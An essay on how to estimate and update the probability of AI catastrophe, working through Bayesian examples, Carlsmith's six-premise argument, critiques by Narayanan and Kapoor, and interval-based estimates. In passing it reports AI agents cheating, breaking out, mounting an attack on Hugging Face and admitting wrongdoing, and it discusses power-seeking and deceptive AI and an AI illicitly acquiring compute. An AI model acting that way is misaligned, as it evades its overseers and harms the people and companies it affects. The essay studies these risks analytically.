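So far AI has caused no catastrophe, and that is evidence too. Suppose that someone a few years ago put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and thought that if one was coming, there was a 20% chance that it would have happened by now. The absence of a catastrophe is then 80% likely if one is coming and certain if not, a likelihood ratio of 0.8. Her estimate should fall to

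(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.20/0.95, or about 21%

If p is the earlier estimate and f is the chance that a catastrophe, if one were going to happen, would have happened by now, then the estimate after years without one is p(1 − f)/(1 − pf). The larger f is, the more those years lower the estimate.

| Chance that a coming catastrophe would have happened by now | Likelihood ratio of its absence | Estimate, from 25% |
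|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 3.2% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 14.3% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 21.1% |
| 2% | 0.98 | 24.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 24.98% |

Someone who expected chatbots to end civilisation by 2025 should have changed her mind almost completely. Someone who thinks that only systems much stronger than today's could cause a catastrophe belongs in the bottom row, and should hardly update. (A person who first formed her estimate this morning should not update either, since she already knew that the world was still here.)

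People draw a similar inference from how mild the incidents have been so far. By Alexander's account, the economist Tyler Cowen found it reassuring that the Hugging Face attack did so little harm. Alexander compares this to a patient who learns she has cancer and takes comfort because her first symptom is only a cough. Häggström also calls such comfort exactly the wrong reaction.

Cowen is right that a mild break-out should lower the estimate, but probably only by a little. Suppose the first serious break-out was 99% likely to be mild if no catastrophe is coming and 90% likely to be mild if one is, because early agents are weak. A mild break-out then lowers an estimate of 25% to 23%. Someone who gave it only a 50% chance of being mild if catastrophe is coming should go from 25% to 14%. Alexander's examples work because everyone knows that cancers grow. The corresponding claim about AI is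 that later agents will be more capable and do more damage. There is good evidence that they will be more capable, but how much damage they will do is part of the dispute.

### Whether the view can be wrong

If quiet years can't lower an estimate, a critic may suspect that nothing can. This criticism has force against anyone who treats every incident as a warning and every quiet year as irrelevant. Suppose someone's estimate is 25%, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious incident this year. If an incident would raise her estimate to 35%, a year without one must lower it to about 20.7%, because the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, has to be 25%.

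Alexander's position passes this test, even though he hardly reacted to the attack. Suppose someone with similar views had thought such an incident 95% likely by now, and it raised her estimate only from 25% to 25.5%. Had no such incident occurred, her estimate should have dropped to 15.5%. *AI 2027* had argued that training AIs to complete tasks would give them goals based on success, while critics thought language models would keep imitating nice people. Agents have since behaved badly, but supporters of the argument took a real risk of being wrong, because years of capable agents that never cheated or broke out would have counted heavily against it.

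The part of the view about much stronger systems is harder to test today, but it can be tested later if the person who holds it says in advance what "much stronger" means. She might choose an AI that can do all of an AI company's research, and think that if a catastrophe is coming, there is a 50% chance it will happen within three years of that AI's arrival. Three years without a catastrophe would then lower her estimate from 25% to 14.3%. Lifland and colleagues expect such an AI in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, so if she agrees with their date, she could have her answer around 2030. The critic would be right about her if the AI arrived, nothing terrible happened, and she then said she had meant something stronger still.

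Sceptics face the same difficulty. Someone who is confident that superhuman AI will be safe can't cite the absence of catastrophes before it exists as evidence, because her opponents expected none then either.

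## Theoretical arguments, and whether their weight can be given a number

Arguments persuaded many people to worry about AI catastrophe years before any AI agent had attacked a company. But an argument contains no new observation, so it is not obvious how it can change a probability. Under Bayes' rule, people are assumed to have already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs, so they would learn nothing from an argument.

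*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the digits of pi. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Any true statement of arithmetic follows logically from any other, so this one follows from 1 + 1 = 2. In probability theory, a statement cannot be less probable than one that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of that digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Real people don't know the digit until they compute it, and they are right to change their minds when they do. Thinking harder can reveal a digit of pi or a consequence of one's own beliefs about AI, though not how a hidden coin landed.

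Several philosophers have tried to account for this kind of learning. Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) was a well-known early attempt, and Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) develops a version of Bayesianism with rules for updating on a newly learned logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true. They require that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits. They describe an algorithm that meets this requirement and, in the long run, obeys a version of conservation of expected evidence. But they call their solution partial and impractical, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it is not obvious that anyone can build a realistic model of people who don't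 see everything they know at once.

None of this work gives a likelihood ratio for a particular argument. Garrabrant and colleagues recall being tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, when a mathematician proved a weaker result about gaps between primes. They could not say by how much. If mathematicians can't measure this for a theorem, we shouldn't expect a precise figure for an argument about superintelligence.

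### Two ways an argument can work

One practical approach is to treat the argument's existence as the observation. Suppose clever people have spent years looking for the best case that AI is dangerous, and that they had a 90% chance of finding one this persuasive if AI is dangerous and a 60% chance if it isn't. The argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. In mathematics, the 60% figure would be tiny, because false claims rarely have proofs that survive checking. It is much higher for claims about the future of technology, because people can build a persuasive case for almost anything and mistakes may take decades to show.

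An argument can also show that someone's existing beliefs conflict. Suppose a woman says that AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. When asked, she gives an 80% chance that AI will become far more capable than people, a 50% chance that such AI would have goals that conflict with ours, and a 50% chance that we would then fail to stop it. Those three figures multiply to 20%, so to be consistent she must change at least one of her four numbers, even though she has learned nothing new about the world.

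She can make her estimates consistent by changing either the steps or the whole. If she trusts her judgement of the steps, she should raise her overall estimate from 2% to 20%, which multiplies her odds by 12. If she trusts her judgement of the whole, she could lower the steps to 37%, 23% and 23% and stay at 2%. Two people can therefore accept the same argument as valid, and one can raise their estimate tenfold while the other keeps theirs unchanged. They disagree about whether people judge better when they break a forecast into steps or when they ask how often similar forecasts come true.

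### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that plan with an understanding of how power works. He defines an existential catastrophe as anything that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

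| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones will be much harder to build than ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
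| This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published his 5% estimate in April 2021 and added a note in May 2022 that it had risen to more than 10%. Modest changes to the individual probabilities can produce a revision of that size. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points takes the total from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by ten points takes it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

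He also warns that people may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. For example, suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of three premises independently has an 80% chance of being true if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each premise considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three are true is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. Someone who conditioned each premise on the earlier ones would give them 50%, 68% and 76%, because each one that comes true is evidence that AI is hard to control.

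The number of premises matters too. A cautious person who never gives a premise more than 90% can't give the conclusion more than 53% with six premises, or 28% with twelve. If she instead lists six dangers and multiplies her chances of surviving each, the same caution keeps her overall chance of survival at or below 53%, which raises her estimate of catastrophe. Carlsmith tried to check for this effect by rewriting his argument with three premises, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is weak protection, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six. He also points out that a short argument can hide necessary steps, which is a reply to those who distrust long chains of reasoning on principle.

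He also thinks his estimate could be too low or too high. The six premises describe only one route to catastrophe, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for other routes involving power-seeking AI. But he also sees the scenario as "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong. The people he discusses AI with are also heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to adjust his numbers for this, though he calls the attempt hazy.

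Other writers replace each premise's single probability with a range. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used this method to put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thought it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. But the overall probability can be high even when most of the possible values are low. Suppose two independent premises are each equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 99%. The product is below 1% in three of the four possible combinations, but the average product is 25%, which is the chance of catastrophe that someone deciding on precautions should use.

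### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these figures assume that the reasoning behind them is adequate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If the report has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the report is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100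 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

With a flaw rate that low, the correction barely affects moderate risks, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. But arguments about AI are much more likely to be flawed than calculations in physics. Ord and colleagues recommend checking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Carlsmith's calculation is a single multiplication, so nearly all the doubt is about the theory that capable planners tend to seek power and the model of the future built from these six premises. Someone who gives the theory and the model a 70% chance each of being adequate would give the argument about a 49% chance of being sound.

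The table applies the formula to Carlsmith's original 5%. Each column uses a different estimate of the risk if his argument is unsound.

| Chance that the argument is sound | 0.1% if unsound | 5% if unsound | 20% if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 5% | 18.5% |

For someone in the middle row, the answer depends mostly on the column, and she can't use Carlsmith's argument to choose it. She needs an estimate that doesn't rely on the argument. That estimate may be slightly lower than the one she held before reading him, because it would be mildly reassuring if the most careful argument for the danger turned out to be worthless.

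The formula changes extreme estimates the most. In his essay on predictable updating, Carlsmith criticised an estimate of one in five million. If someone with that estimate allows a 1% chance that her reasons are flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if they are, she should raise it to about one in 10,000, which is 500 times higher. A pessimist whose argument implies a 99% risk, but who thinks the argument is 20% likely to be flawed and would put the risk at 10% if it were, should lower his estimate to 81%.

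### How one forecaster got to 17.42%

The Effective Altruism Forum post that arrived at 17.42% used a calculation of the same form. It started from eleven claims, collected by the podcast host Liron Shapira, any one of which would be a reason not to expect doom. They include the claims that human-level AI isn't coming soon, that intelligence brings moral goodness, and that people could stop a misaligned AI in time. The writer multiplied the probabilities that each claim is false and got 42.22%. This result was then given a weight of 40% against the superforecasters' much lower figure, as if the chain of reasoning had a 40% chance of being sound.

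The year's news had given the writer reasons both to raise and to lower the chain's estimate of catastrophe. AI agents had improved quickly, and some had done things that they admitted were wrong, which counted against the idea that intelligence brings goodness. But several serious incidents had also occurred, all short of catastrophe, and governments and companies had reacted. The writer concluded that danger would probably emerge gradually, and became more hopeful that people would stop a misaligned AI. Overall, the estimate rose by less than five percentage points.

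The change of method mattered far more. A year earlier, the writer had reduced the chain's result with several "Bayes factors" (another name for likelihood ratios), which together divided the odds by about 17. One was based on the failure of every past prediction of the end of the world, and another on the apparent calm of AI developers and officials, who would presumably be the first to see real danger. The writer now rejects both, because most past prophets of doom knew little about the science they were warning about, and insiders may see a danger and carry on anyway. Many insiders are also no longer calm. The writer also cut the weight given to the superforecasters from 80% to 60%.

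The new method would have turned the previous year's 37.5% into 15.5%, using the same superforecaster median and none of the year's news. The news then adds less than two points. Keeping the superforecasters' weight at 80% would have given 9.1%, about half the published figure.

The revision may have been reasonable. Noticing that one's earlier reasoning was bad is a kind of logical learning, and there is no reason to correct a mistake slowly. But the writer's present view of the eleven claims is compatible with anything from 4% (under the old discount) to 42% (with no discount). The two decimal places in 17.42% come from the arithmetic and don't reflect how uncertain the estimate is, since the choice between defensible methods can change it tenfold.

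### Too unreliable for policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of superintelligent AI. The second is to derive the probability from a trusted theory, as asteroid researchers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones nobody has seen. No such theory covers the technology and politics that AI risk depends on. The third is for the forecaster to offer her own judgement and point to her forecasting record.

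They reply that her record can't show whether she is good at judging very unlikely events. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which is better. The number is so large because the two forecasters predict different events, few of which are rare. If both predicted the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough, but nobody has a thousand events comparable to AI catastrophe.

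Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. Carlsmith has a similar worry about his own social circle, but theirs covers the whole field. Their main concern is political. They think that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one.

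Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they think the probabilities given for AI catastrophe have too little support. Shapira's show *Doom Debates* was therefore unfair to say, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), that their essay misunderstands basic Bayesian ideas. A reader's comment under the essay raises a better objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would probably increase the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor claim both.

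According to another comment, the risk depends on what people do about it. A large asteroid is less likely to kill everyone if someone intends to deflect it, so a low estimate that assumes a successful deflection is no reason to cancel the deflection mission. We can estimate the asteroid risk as if nobody will act, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products more controllable as part of normal business. Two people's estimates of P(doom) can therefore differ just because they assume different amounts of safety work.

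### What a single number leaves out

Scott Alexander defends assigning probabilities to unique events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Nobody objects when an expert calls a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely", but the word could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might want to act differently in the two cases. A number expresses the same judgement more clearly. He also points to studies in which the best forecasters' precise answers were more accurate than rounded ones, so that events they rate at 23% happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than most others, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a tentative opinion.

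He is right that a vague word has no advantage over a rough number. But the studies of precise answers cover questions that were later settled, so they provide little guidance on AI catastrophe.

One of Alexander's examples also shows what a single number omits. He gives a 50% chance of heads both to a fair coin and to a coin he knows is biased in an unknown direction. He explains that 50% describes the balance between outcomes and doesn't measure how much anyone knows. But the two coins call for very different updates. Suppose the biased coin lands on one side 90% of the time. After a single toss comes up heads, the chance of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 82% for the biased coin and stays at 50% for the fair one. Likewise, two people who both put AI catastrophe at 10% may be right to respond very differently to the same news.

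### Theories that predict the same present

A more radical objection applies even to a forecaster with unlimited intelligence. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks agree on it given the available data. The chance of an asteroid impact qualifies, because observations of orbits eventually push everyone towards the same answer, but the paper argues that the chance of AI catastrophe does not. If one theory predicts catastrophe through deceptive AI, another predicts safety through sound institutions, and both predict exactly the world we see today, then today's world has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. Another year without catastrophe, if both theories predict it, also leaves everyone's estimate at their prior.

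The author argues that averaging over many theories may not soften such disagreements, though it is supposed to. Ideal reasoners in this tradition give simpler theories higher priors, but a theory's simplicity depends on the language used to state it. Someone who thinks in terms of misaligned goals can describe a dangerous future more briefly than a safe one, while the reverse is true for someone who thinks in terms of institutions. Changing the language can therefore shift weight from a whole family of dangerous futures to a family of safe ones.

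New events may not help either, because the two sides may interpret them in opposite ways. If an AI model finds many unknown security holes, one side sees capabilities growing faster than control, and the other sees a warning that will lead to regulation.

A commenter on the essay replied by imagining a planet that no meteor has ever hit. If its inhabitants saw a moon-sized one approaching, they could work out from physics that they were in danger. The commenter thinks a patient enough reasoner could do the same for AI, because the world is full of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics. The author answered that everyone agrees on how meteors work, but people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. A large amount of data doesn't help resolve that dispute unless the rival theories make different predictions about the data.

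The claim about likelihood ratios is true by definition, so the objection depends on whether rival theories of AI make the same predictions about the present. It seems unlikely that their predictions are exactly the same. If what happened had a probability of 95% under one theory and 60% under the other, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, and five independent differences of that size would favour the first theory by about ten to one. Before 2026, the two sides disagreed about whether agents trained to complete tasks would cheat and break out, which is one such difference. The objection is much stronger for claims about what AI far beyond today's will do, since both sides can often adjust those claims without changing what they expect this year.

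The essay's ideal reasoner also knows every consequence of every theory, so no argument could teach it anything. Some of the disagreement between people, however, may persist only because they haven't worked out what their own theories imply. They could reduce that part by arguing, even without new data.

The author adds that nobody can define "permanent loss of humanity's potential" in a way that a finite stretch of history could confirm, because humanity might always recover later. This is a problem for broad definitions of doom, but it doesn't affect the probability that no humans will be alive in 2100.

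### Working with ranges

Someone persuaded by part of this criticism can give a range instead of a single number. Economists use the term partial identification for cases where data narrow a quantity to an interval but not to a single point. Suppose a reader can defend any prior from 1% to 20% and thinks an argument has a likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 5. At the low end, she multiplies odds of 1/99 by 1.2 and gets a posterior of about 1.2%. At the high end, she multiplies odds of 1/4 by 5 and gets about 56%.

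| What she can settle | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1–20% | 1.2–5 | 1.2–56% |
| The likelihood ratio | 1–20% | 2 | 2–33% |
| The prior | 5% | 1.2–5 | 5.9–21% |

The full range is so wide that it barely counts as an opinion. About 70% of its width on the log-odds scale comes from the prior, so she would gain more by examining her general view of how technologies go wrong than by further debating the strength of this one argument.

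More arguments of uncertain strength would widen the range. A second independent argument, also with a ratio between 1.2 and 5, would change it to between 1.4% and 86%. Both ends rise, so she can be sure that the argument counts in favour of danger while becoming less sure of the overall probability. She should also avoid treating the midpoint as her real estimate, because she could have used any reasons to prefer the middle to narrow the range.

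Some decisions don't require a narrower range. The lowest value in hers is 1.2%, so she should support any precaution that is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1%. Her range can't settle whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile only above 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. That is stricter than her range requires, but someone who can defend a prior of one in a million would have reason to agree with them.

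She can also estimate things that the evidence bears on more directly. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares P(doom) with the fatality rate of covid, which researchers estimated using quantities such as the hospitalisation rate. For AI, the counterparts include how often current safety methods fail and the conditions under which models deceive people. Researchers can measure these, and people who disagree about extinction can agree on the results. Estimating the probability of extinction from those results still requires judgement.

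The 2026 essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on events that would precede a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and on which way each event should move their estimates. This would prevent both sides from claiming the same event as support, but it would take several events to bring their estimates together. Suppose a sceptic at 1% and a pessimist at 20% agree that each event has a likelihood ratio of 4. After one event, they are at 4% and 50%, further apart in percentage points than when they started. After five independent events, they are at 91% and 99.6%. If they had also agreed on how likely each event was without a catastrophe, they could learn from years in which none of the events occurred.
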